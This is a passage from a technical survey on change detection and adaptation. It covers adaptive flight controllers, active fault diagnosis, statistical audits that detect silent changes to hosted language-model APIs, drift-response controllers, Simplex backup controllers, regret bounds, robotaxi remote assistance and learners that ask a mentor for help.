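The controller also compensated for changes to the aircraft. Engineers once replaced half of the horizontal tail with a distorted part that had made another aircraft roll, and the handling did not change. Pilots generally liked this, but they were uneasy about losing familiar cues. For example, lowering the landing gear normally disturbs an aircraft's balance slightly, which confirms that the lever has worked, but the X-15-3's controller cancelled the disturbance.

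Adaptation can remove even the evidence that feedback leaves. In the fixed-heater example, suppose the thermometer starts to read 2 degrees too low. The observer partly follows the false reading, which leaves a residual of −1. If the observer also learns the room's rate of heat loss, it can bring the residual to zero by raising its estimate of that rate by a quarter, as if a window were open. The error then reappears only when conditions change. If someone later doubles the heater's power, the room settles at 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 18, but the model predicts 16.

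Cao and colleagues' neural-network observer also tracked a smoothly growing sensor error, but they argue it is reasonable to expect faults to be irregular rather than smooth. That expectation fits a broken wire better than a sensor that drifts as it ages.

### Injecting a test signal

Engineers can separate such explanations by disturbing the system on purpose, which they call *active fault diagnosis*. They work out how the system would respond to different signals under each explanation, then choose a signal that makes the responses differ as much as possible without disturbing the system too much. The signal only has to separate the explanations still in doubt, so this is less demanding than persistent excitation, which has to determine every parameter.

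In the room with the thermostat, the remaining explanations are a weak heater and an open window. Suppose an engineer suspends the thermostat and varies the power around 12.5 in a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per hour. For each unit of power, the temperatures predicted by the two explanations differ by a wave of amplitude

0.2ω / √((1 + ω²)(1.25² + ω²)).

A very slow signal can't distinguish the two faults because both lead to the same settled temperature at any given power, nor can a very fast one, because the room has no time to respond. The signal works best at an ω of about 1.1, or one cycle every 5.6 hours, where the temperatures under the two faults differ by 0.089 degrees per unit of power.

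The engineer must also choose between a long, gentle test and a short, disruptive one. Suppose the thermometer takes a reading every minute, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. Varying the power by 0.5 for one full cycle moves the room's temperature by about 0.3 degrees either way, and typically produces evidence of about 60 to 1 for the right explanation. Switching the heater off produces at least as much evidence in nine minutes, but cools the room by about 1.5 degrees. The evidence grows with the square of the signal's size, so halving the signal makes the test about four times as long. On an aircraft, a strong signal may be dangerous, while a weak one leaves the fault undetected for longer.

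The X-15-3's controller ran this kind of test throughout each flight by producing a small oscillation and using it to set the gain. Engineers chose a frequency above that of the aircraft's natural motion and below that of its lowest structural vibration, so that the oscillation would excite neither.

On the ground simulator, this signal sometimes failed to get through because play in the control linkage kept small movements from completing the loop. With no oscillation to hold it down, the gain drifted too high, and the pilot's controls shook once a larger movement took up the play. Engineers almost eliminated the shaking by slowing the actuators and making the gain fall faster. The controller had raised the gain because it detected no response, and a test signal that cannot reach the part under test gives false reassurance in the same way.

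### Dual control

A controller's ordinary actions can also serve as tests. Engineers call Feldbaum's balance between probing and caution *dual control* because each action both steers the system and provides information about it.

Suppose a motor's output is y = gu + noise, where u is the command and g is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is an output of 1, and each step costs (y − 1)². Leaving out the noise, which adds the same amount whatever the command, the expected cost of the next step is

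½(u − 1)² + ½(−u − 1)² = 1 + u².

A controller that optimizes only for the next step sets u = 0 and incurs a loss of 1. That command provides no information about g, so the controller repeats it at every later step, for a total loss of 10 over ten steps.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the controller begins with u = 0.5. The first step has a cost of 1.25, but the sign of the output matches the sign of g about 98% of the time, so the controller can usually hit the target from the second step on. Its expected cost over ten steps is about 1.3.

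Real problems are much harder to solve exactly, because the controller would have to compute how each possible action affects the information it will have at every later step. Designers therefore usually approximate, for example by adding a separate test signal.

### Testing a hosted language model

Many companies use a language model that runs on a provider's computers, and the provider can change the model or the software around it without telling them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

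A customer who notices different answers in everyday use cannot easily tell whether the model or its users have changed. Repeating a fixed set of test prompts rules out a change in users as the cause. If the distribution of answers still changes, the cause lies on the provider's side, though it may be the hardware or hidden instructions to the model rather than the model itself.

Comparing answers word for word does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to hosted versions of two models and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and in how the chips compute.

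A statistical test allows for such variation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from the hosted model with a sample from a trusted reference, which can be the original model or the same service at an earlier date. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic described earlier for testing inputs, and measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match.

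Suppose the reference gives "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the service gives "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The similarity is 2 within each pair and averages 1 between the pairs, so the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets and compared the first 50 tokens of the answers. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected a change 77.4% of the time. The changes included hidden watermarks and *quantisation*, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test was much worse at detecting the smallest loss of precision, from 32 to 16 bits.

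In the summer of 2024, a test of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models flagged 11 as different from the models Meta published. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected by chance. Some services differed from Meta's published model by more than a different model would have.

Cai and colleagues found that the test detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did hardly better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the altered model. They also warned that honest providers who run the same model on different software can fail the test.

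### Choosing prompts that react to small changes

Later methods get more information from each request. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and some services report the highest of these. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, discussed earlier, sends the single letter "x", requests one token and compares the average logarithms of the reported probabilities. This test can detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, reported these probabilities.

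Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place, so that a tiny change in the model can decide between them. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by Δ, it picks the leading one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)),

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A small change in Δ changes p by p(1 − p)/T per unit, while the variance of each answer is p(1 − p). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives the information in one answer:

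p(1 − p) / T².

At a temperature of 1, the information is 0.25 from a tied prompt and 0.20 from a prompt with a gap of 1, so the choice of prompt hardly matters. At a temperature of 0.1, the tied prompt gives 25 and the other gives 0.0045, about 5,500 times less. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the information from a tied prompt grows without limit for almost any small change, while the information from a prompt without a tie falls to zero.

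The method finds tied prompts by sending many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose answers differ. It then samples each of these 50 times as a baseline. Each later check uses five prompts, three times each. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model with two equally likely answers would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

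The table compares the methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from a later test with more models.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.67 | $146 |
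| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Reported probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 live services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public record of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that one of these changes was the replacement of a Mistral model with a different, larger one. The causes of the other seven remain uncertain.

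*KBF* (2026) uses fixed factual questions with numerical answers as a model's fingerprint. It measures how often the original model's answers differ from its stored ones, then tests whether a service's answers differ from them significantly more often. For example, if the original model's mismatch rate is at most 5%, six mismatches in 50 questions would trigger an alarm at the 5% significance level.

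A change that affects only some requests takes longer to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) recommends counting telltale answers for such changes instead of averaging a score. If a tenth of requests go to a substitute, the average shifts a tenth as much as it would if all of them did, and detecting the shift takes roughly 100 times as many requests. But if the substitute gives half of its answers in a form that the original never uses, 59 requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. It also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services it tested in their plain form. These results address the earlier test's problems with dilution and software differences.

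### What fixed prompts miss

The argument about the unused motor applies to prompts too. A test cannot distinguish two models that answer all of its prompts the same way, however much they differ on other prompts. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the provider Groq's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia snippets and general chat but failed on coding.

Retraining a model usually changes more than the behaviour it targets. Gao and colleagues could detect training on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. However, a popular retraining method called LoRA changes the weights much less. In one model, the change after one training step was smaller by a factor of about 3,000. Every detection method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* had trouble detecting LoRA training. Some changes do not touch the weights. A provider could make answers shorter without affecting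 the first token, or add a filter that blocks one topic. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also send them to the original model.

Customers can reduce these gaps by adding prompts from their own work, but they still need to find out whether a detected change matters. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the size of a difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much coding accuracy differed. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between its audit results and accuracy on difficult science questions. But services that differed severely from the original passed fewer computer tasks as the tasks got longer.

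Many companies measure quality by having a second language model, the judge, grade the answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that the judge is often a hosted model too, so the grades may fall only because the judge has changed. A company can check for this by storing some old answers and having the judge grade them again. Any lasting shift in those grades must come from the judge.

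## What a system should do after an alarm

After an alarm, whether a motor has reversed or a provider has replaced a model, the system or its operators still have to choose a response, often before they are sure of the cause. Some responses are much harder to undo than others.

### From carrying on to retraining

The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how far they commit the system.

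| Response | What it changes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | A false alarm, or a change that does no harm |
| Gather labels | Nothing yet | The cause or the harm is unclear |
| Recalibrate | A threshold or the stated confidence | The model still ranks cases well, but its scores have shifted |
| Freeze learning | Updates stop and the current model stays | A sensor, data feed or reward may be faulty |
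| Use a fallback | A simpler or more cautious mode takes over | The risk is too high to wait for a diagnosis |
| Roll back | An earlier version returns | A recent update did the damage |
| Switch to a stored controller | Another complete rule for acting takes over | A known regime has returned, or a known part has failed |
| Adapt or retrain | The model itself | The world has changed for good, and data from the new regime are sound |

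Kelly and colleagues recalibrated the breast-screening system by changing its threshold. Rolling back to an earlier version would repair a classifier that had collapsed through its own updates, but it may not help after a real change in the world, because that version also learned in the old regime.

Freezing the model is a good first step when the data are in doubt. The system can keep recording data and learn from them later if they turn out to be sound, but the influence of bad data is hard to remove once a model has learned from them. A frozen model can still give bad answers, so the system may also need a fallback.

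It is often better to check what caused an alarm before adapting, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that adapting at once gains 10 units if the world has changed but loses 50 if a sensor has failed, and that collecting enough labels to tell which has happened uses up 2 units. If p is the probability of a failed sensor, adapting at once gains 10(1 − p) − 50p on average. Checking first, and adapting only if the change is real, gains 10(1 − p) − 2. Adapting at once is therefore better only if p is below 4%.

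### Choosing a response under a limit on risk

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) automate this choice with a program called Drift2Act. It tracks several signals, including the maximum mean discrepancy, a domain classifier and the model's average uncertainty. It uses them to estimate the probability of each of four explanations: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift, or a shift in one subgroup. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, allowing some chance that the correct explanation changes at each step. Lamaakal and colleagues trained this part on simulated shifts of known type.

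They also used simulated shifts to measure how much each response helps. For each response, the table gives the cost they assigned to it and the average fall in the error rate, in percentage points, 150 steps after the response.

| | Recalibrate | Test-time adaptation | Request labels | Hand over cases | Roll back | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 3.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
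| Concept shift | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Subgroup shift | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 per label | 0.3 | 1.5 | 12 |

Drift2Act weights these gains by its current probabilities and subtracts a multiple of the cost. If it gives covariate shift a probability of 80% and concept shift 20%, the expected gain is 6.2 points from test-time adaptation and 3.5 from labels. With the probabilities reversed, the gains are 3.8 and 6.5. The list of explanations doesn't include faulty sensors. A dirty lens would probably look like covariate shift, and Drift2Act would then tend to adapt the model to the dirty images.

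Drift2Act also has a safeguard that does not depend on the diagnosis. It draws a random sample from a window of 1,024 past cases, obtains the correct labels, and computes a sequential upper bound on the model's average error in that window. While the bound is at most 20%, Drift2Act may continue, recalibrate, request labels or run test-time adaptation. Above 20%, it hands cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a rollback, or retraining if the last rollback was too recent.

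Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images in which a model looks for tumours. The stream of images moved from one hospital to another and later returned to an earlier one. A violation is a step where the error rate exceeded 20%, and recovery time is the number of steps from the start of a shift until the error rate returned to 20% or less.

| Method | Violations | Total cost | Recovery time |
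|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms alone | 46 | 3.2 | 210 |
| Constant test-time adaptation | 3 | 58.0 | 74 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 41.5 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 18.7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act with the bound | 0 | 24.6 | 62 |

All the methods except scheduled retraining detected the shifts after about 20 steps, so the differences in results came mostly from how the methods responded. The diagnosis also helped. With a single drift score in place of the four probabilities, violations rose from 0 to 4 and recovery took 90 steps.

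Drift2Act's result of zero violations needs careful interpretation, because violations count only errors on cases that the system kept. A controller that handed over every case would also have zero violations, and the results do not include the share of cases that Drift2Act handed over.

### What the guarantee covers when labels arrive late

The theorem behind the safeguard guarantees that, with 95% probability over the whole run, the bound never falls below the model's true average error in the window ending at the current step. In the experiments, however, labels took 50 steps to arrive, so the published algorithm samples from a window that ended 50 steps earlier. Its guarantee therefore covers those older cases, not the newest ones.

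Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 5% to 40%. The average over 1,024 cases passes 20% only after about 440 bad steps, and labels arrive 50 steps late, so the guarantee would allow the model to keep predicting for about 490 steps with 40% of its answers wrong. Most of that delay comes from the length of the window, but a shorter window would give fewer cases to sample. The bound also applies to the model before the adaptation it permits. The adapted model gets its first check at the next step, on cases that are at least 50 steps old.

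In practice the bound adds a margin for sampling error, and under the published formula this margin is far too wide for the experiment's settings. Drift2Act requests at most 64 labels at a time. At step 1,000, a sample of 64 has a margin of about 45 percentage points, so the bound would exceed the 20% limit even if the model had made no mistakes. Getting below the limit would take about 370 error-free labels, but the reported total cost of 24.6 corresponds to fewer than 500 labels in the whole stream. The experiment therefore probably did not use the bound exactly as published. Its results support checking a random sample before adapting, but they are weak evidence for the 95% guarantee.

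Longer label delays slowed the controller's recovery. It recovered in 54 steps with immediate labels. When labels arrived 100 steps late, it took 78 steps and had one violation.

### Switching among stored controllers

A system that meets the same regimes repeatedly can store a model and a controller for each, a design that control engineers call *multiple-model adaptive control*. Every model predicts the next measurement, and the system keeps a score of its recent errors,

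J_i(t) = λJ_i(t − 1) + e_i(t)²,

where e_i is the error of model i and λ is slightly below 1, so that old errors fade. The system then uses the controller that belongs to the model with the lowest score.

Noise can make two controllers' scores cross repeatedly, and the frequent switching that results is dangerous even if each controller is safe on its own. Suppose a system's state is two numbers, a and b. Controller 1 sets the next a to 2b and the next b to 0. Controller 2 sets the next a to 0 and the next b to 2a. Either controller, used alone, brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if the state starts at a = 1 and b = 0 and the controllers alternate, beginning with controller 2, the non-zero number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and onward without limit.

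A *dwell time* prevents this by forbidding another switch for a set period. In the example, two steps would be enough. *Hysteresis* requires the rival to be better by a clear margin, such as a score at least 20% lower. If the current model scored 10, the system would keep it when a rival scored 9.8 and switch only when the rival reached 8. Both rules also delay the response to a real change. Drift2Act uses dwell times of at least 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 between retrainings.

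Anderson points out that switching controllers because of a low score may itself cause instability, since a model identified from a plant's data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers.

The current regime may also be missing from the library. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) describes an agent that adds to its library as it goes. For each regime, the agent learns a model of the dynamics and rewards, along with a policy (a rule for choosing actions). It detects changes with a multivariate version of the CUSUM. If a stored model fits the new data, the agent reuses that model's policy. Otherwise, it starts a new model and policy. In simulated control tasks, it outperformed agents that had trained in advance to adapt quickly, especially when the new regimes were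 unlike those they had trained on.

Alegre and colleagues show that the cost of a late alarm is roughly the reward that the right policy would have earned during the delay, minus what the old policy earned. Combined with Lorden's formula for the delay, this has an odd consequence. Suppose the loss per step is proportional to the size of a shift in a Gaussian mean. Halving the shift halves the loss per step but makes the delay four times as long, so the total loss doubles. A small change can therefore cost more than a large one if it lasts long enough. (The formula assumes that the agent knows both distributions, while this agent has to learn them.)

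### Correcting the actions of a frozen policy

Sometimes a system can keep its policy and change only how it carries out the actions. Zhang and colleagues did this with BAPR, using a simulated running robot whose motors reversed without notice. They trained one policy for a single pattern of reversal and then froze it. During operation, software infers the current pattern and flips the sign of each command that would otherwise have the wrong effect. This avoids switching between separately trained policies, which may have learned incompatible gaits.

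The software keeps a probability for each of the four known patterns and assumes a 0.2% chance of a change at every step. One odd movement therefore rarely displaces a pattern that already has a high probability, which has much the same effect as hysteresis. The software identified the right pattern in 98.55% of steps and typically took three steps to detect a switch to another.

The table gives the average return, or total reward, over ten training runs in which the pattern changed every 250 steps.

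| Controller | Return |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy without correction | 340 |
| Single policy trained with SAC, a standard method | 2,287 |
| BAPR | 3,297 |
| Frozen policy corrected with the true pattern | 3,422 |

Having to infer the pattern lowered BAPR's score by only 125 points. BAPR beat SAC by an average of 1,010 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 392 to 1,628, but it failed a stricter test that Zhang and colleagues had registered in advance. The test required BAPR to beat SAC in at least 8 of the 10 training runs and 24 of the 30 combinations of run and test stream, and it did so in 7 and 23. The test also required the frozen policy, when given the true pattern, to beat SAC by at least 10% in eight runs, and it did so in seven. In the three runs that BAPR lost, the return would have been between 2% below and 4% above SAC's even with perfect knowledge of the pattern. The weakness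 was therefore mostly in the frozen policy, which a better detector could not have fixed.

The comparison also favours BAPR somewhat. All the policies had the same amount of practice, but BAPR's inference software had extra training data labelled with the true pattern.

A more accurate diagnosis does not always improve the response. In a second task, a simulated arm called Reacher, combining evidence over time raised the share of correct diagnoses from 51% to 81% but did not improve the return. A wrong diagnosis does little immediate harm if the misdiagnosed motors are barely moving.

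BAPR requires a complete list of possible patterns in advance, and the correction has to be physically possible. For example, it can undo a reversal by flipping a sign, but it can't restore a dead motor with any command.

### A verified backup controller

Unlike the responses so far, which depend on a diagnosis or on labels, the *Simplex architecture* needs neither to protect a system from a bad learned controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers, and updating running ones, on safety-critical systems. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified backup, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the monitor switches to the backup if the main controller's actions may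 become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car may travel 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch to the backup when the gap falls to 42 metres. It might wait for a gap of 60 metres before switching back, to avoid alternating rapidly between the two. The same rule applies whatever caused the learned controller to come too close.

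But the backup's proof depends on the regime too. If worn brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, and a car that starts braking at 40 will reach the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. A distance sensor that reads too high would have a similar effect. Simplex can therefore remove the need to diagnose a bad learned controller, but the system still has to detect damage to the parts that the backup and the monitor rely on. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, so a backup should use a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor.

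Caution can also restrict the learned controller more than necessary. Engineers can usually prove that the backup works from only some states, and the learned controller has to stay within those states even if the backup would also work from others. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) loosen this restriction for mobile robots by verifying several backups and working out, during operation, which states are safe in the current context. The system can also switch safely from one backup to another. In their tests, the design kept the robot safe when they injected faults. However, each new use needs its own switching rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the design as a practical complement to verification when engineers cannot verify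 a whole learned system.

### The case for steady forgetting

A learner can also adapt without a detector. It can *discount* old observations by giving each one slightly less weight than the next, learn only from a recent window, or restart on a fixed schedule. These methods need no alarm threshold and produce no false alarms.

If a quantity moves by a small random amount at every step, there is no change point to find, and discounting old data can be the best way to track it. When both the movements and the noise are Gaussian, no method estimates the quantity more accurately than the Kalman filter. The filter's learning rate settles at a constant, which means it discounts old data at a steady rate.

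The comparison is different if the quantity stays still for a long time and then jumps. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 has a typical error of 0.23, however long the regime lasts. A learner that averages all the data since the last change has a typical error of 0.03 after 1,000 observations. After a jump of 1, the constant-rate learner takes 22 observations to adjust to 90% of it, while a CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 raises an alarm after about 15. Using the detector is therefore about as fast, and it gives much more accurate estimates between changes.

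A similar dispute exists in test-time adaptation. *RDumb* (2023) resets the adapting model to its original state at fixed intervals, regardless of the data. This works well when the model adapts quickly, because each reset loses little and comes before the model can collapse. But *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, and argues that no single interval is likely to suit every case. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead triggers resets with two drift detectors. On nine streams of a million images each, this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over fixed resets, a modest gain given the added complexity.

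A single fixed policy for every regime is simpler still. It works if the regimes require similar actions, but has to compromise if they require opposite ones. In the earlier example of a motor that might be reversed, the best fixed command was zero, which never moved the motor. On Reacher, where scores closer to zero are better, a single policy trained on all the patterns scored −27.1 on average, against −6.8 for BAPR.

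### What the regret bounds show

Theorists compare these methods by their *regret*, the total reward that an agent loses by not always choosing the best action for the current regime. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) collects the proven bounds for reinforcement learning with abrupt changes. The table shows how the bounds for one class of problems depend on the number of episodes T and the number of changes N, omitting logarithms and factors for problem size. The last column is for a million episodes and ten changes.

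| Method | Bound on regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | N^(1/4) × T^(3/4) | 56,000 |
| Restarts on a schedule | N^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 22,000 |
| DARLING, which restarts after an alarm | √(NT) | 3,200 |
| Limit for any method | √(NT) | 3,200 |

DARLING also doesn't need to know in advance how often changes happen, unlike the versions of discounting and scheduled restarts in the table. However, its bound holds only if the changes are large enough to detect, far enough apart, and visible in situations the agent can reach. The other bounds are also only upper limits, and a better proof might lower them. *Bandits* are simpler problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns the reward of the one it chose. For these, *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) describes a method that restarts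 at random times and still achieves the best possible rate, but it has to know how often changes happen. Detection may therefore help mainly by removing the need for that knowledge, rather than by improving the rate.

Such bounds can also be of very little practical use. The same 2024 paper examines MASTER, then a leading method, which was claimed to achieve the best rate without advance knowledge. Its detector cannot raise an alarm in any run shorter than 1.24 billion steps, so in practice it behaves like a method that restarts at random. Its regret bound exceeds the worst possible regret until about 400 trillion steps. The *DARLING* paper later reported an error in the proof.

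If the world changes by a fixed amount at every step, even the best method's regret grows in proportion to time, because whatever an agent learns goes out of date as fast as it learns it.

### When detection is worth the trouble

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. Their method, DAL, runs an ordinary bandit learner and restarts it when a detector finds a change in the rewards. In simulated problems with abrupt changes, DAL had less regret than discounting, sliding windows and scheduled restarts. Its lead was largest with about nine changes in 50,000 steps and smallest with about 660, when the detector missed more of the changes.

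DAL was also tested under gradual drift against WeightUCB, a discounting method that was given the true amount of drift in advance. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 7.3 times as much regret as DAL in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. As the drift became faster, WeightUCB came to have less regret than DAL in two of the three problem types and came within 3 to 4% of DAL's regret in the third. Occasional restarts suffice under slow drift because the regime stays close to stable for long enough. When drift is fast, the learner's estimates become wrong before the detector has enough evidence of a change.

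DAL is also meant to detect changes in options the learner avoids, by trying a small set of test actions on a schedule. But with ten test actions and 50,000 steps, DAL's published formula would at first schedule the tests only about every 165,000 steps, so there would be almost no tests after the round that follows each restart. The detector in these experiments also monitored the learner's own choices, and most alarms probably came from there. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether DAL would discover that an avoided option had improved.

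Steadily forgetting old data works better than detecting changes when the world changes continuously or very often, the designer knows roughly how fast it changes, and reliable feedback keeps arriving. A fixed policy is enough when one way of acting works in every regime. Detection is worth its delays and false alarms when regimes last much longer than it takes to detect a change, or when old regimes return and the system can reuse what it stored.

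Detection also has an advantage when the feedback is faulty. These comparisons of regret leave that case out, because in all of them the world had really changed and the feedback was sound. If a thermometer starts to read 2 degrees too low, a learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 absorbs 90% of the error within 22 readings.

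## Human answers as a signal of change

Anyone who checked that thermometer against another could correct the error in a minute. A learning system can ask such a person for help when its situation looks unfamiliar. How well this works depends on what triggers the question, what the person sees, what the answer allows the system to do, and what the system does while waiting.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

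Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, send such questions every day. In early 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published letters in which several companies describe the process. Waymo's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent trained for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, and others are harder, such as how to get around an obstacle. At another company, Motional, the car stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest a different one.

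At both companies the answer is only advice, which the software is supposed to refuse if it looks unsafe. Tesla's agents, by contrast, may drive the car themselves as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average. The software keeps control of the car in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives. If the car loses contact with the agents, it can look for a safe place to pull over. But according to the company's filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026), a car that has asked for confirmation at a traffic light without power waits until someone answers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably falls short of "level 4" automation, in which the system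 has to manage without a person.

### The theory of asking for help

Ideally, a system would need less help as it learned. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is possible if some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the learner receives an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ be the probability that the chosen action avoids catastrophe at that step. The chance of getting through T steps is then

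μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the learner's own. This is a strict standard because small risks accumulate. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

The learner never observes μ and cannot safely experiment, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

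|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds little risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, despite this assumption, a learner that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. To illustrate their construction with example numbers, suppose inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct choice between two actions. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. Over a million steps it guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

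The learner can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor. It asks some questions at random, and it also asks whenever the input is too far from every earlier case that would justify the action it is about to take. The learning limits how many mistakes it makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. If n numbers describe each input, the bounds depend on T as follows, apart from constants and logarithms:

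regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The regret shrinks towards zero as T grows. The number of questions grows more slowly than T, so the learner asks on a shrinking share of steps. With one number per input and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and a question on 10% of steps. With ten numbers, they give a regret of 0.52 and a question on 72% of steps, and the share would not fall to 10% until step 10⁴². These are upper limits, so a real learner may do much better, but a camera image has far more than ten numbers.

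In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so if the agent falls into a trap, its regret includes all the reward it can no longer earn. The agent's average regret and the rate at which it asks questions both still go to zero.

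*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that decides when to defer to a mentor without using a measure of distance. The agent keeps many models of the world and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It selects the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, then plans for the worst case among them. It defers when the mentor seems likely to do better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

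This makes the agent wary of anything that has never happened before. Suppose it has never hit a tram. For the true model of the world there is a twin that makes identical predictions until the first collision, after which all reward stops forever. No past observation can count against the twin. While the twin is among the models the agent considers, the agent will avoid the collision or defer. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent ever being the first to cause such an event is at most

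(1 − β) / (initial probability of the twin).

If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal because the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

### When the mentor is wrong

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. A learner that copies a reckless mentor has no regret, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not cover disasters that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster.

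A change of regime can also make the mentor's old answers wrong, though Plaut and colleagues' theory assumes that the mentor's rule never changes. Suppose a learner has asked about many feverish patients before the new virus in the sepsis example arrives. The next feverish patient looks just like the earlier ones, so the distance check does not prompt the learner to ask again.

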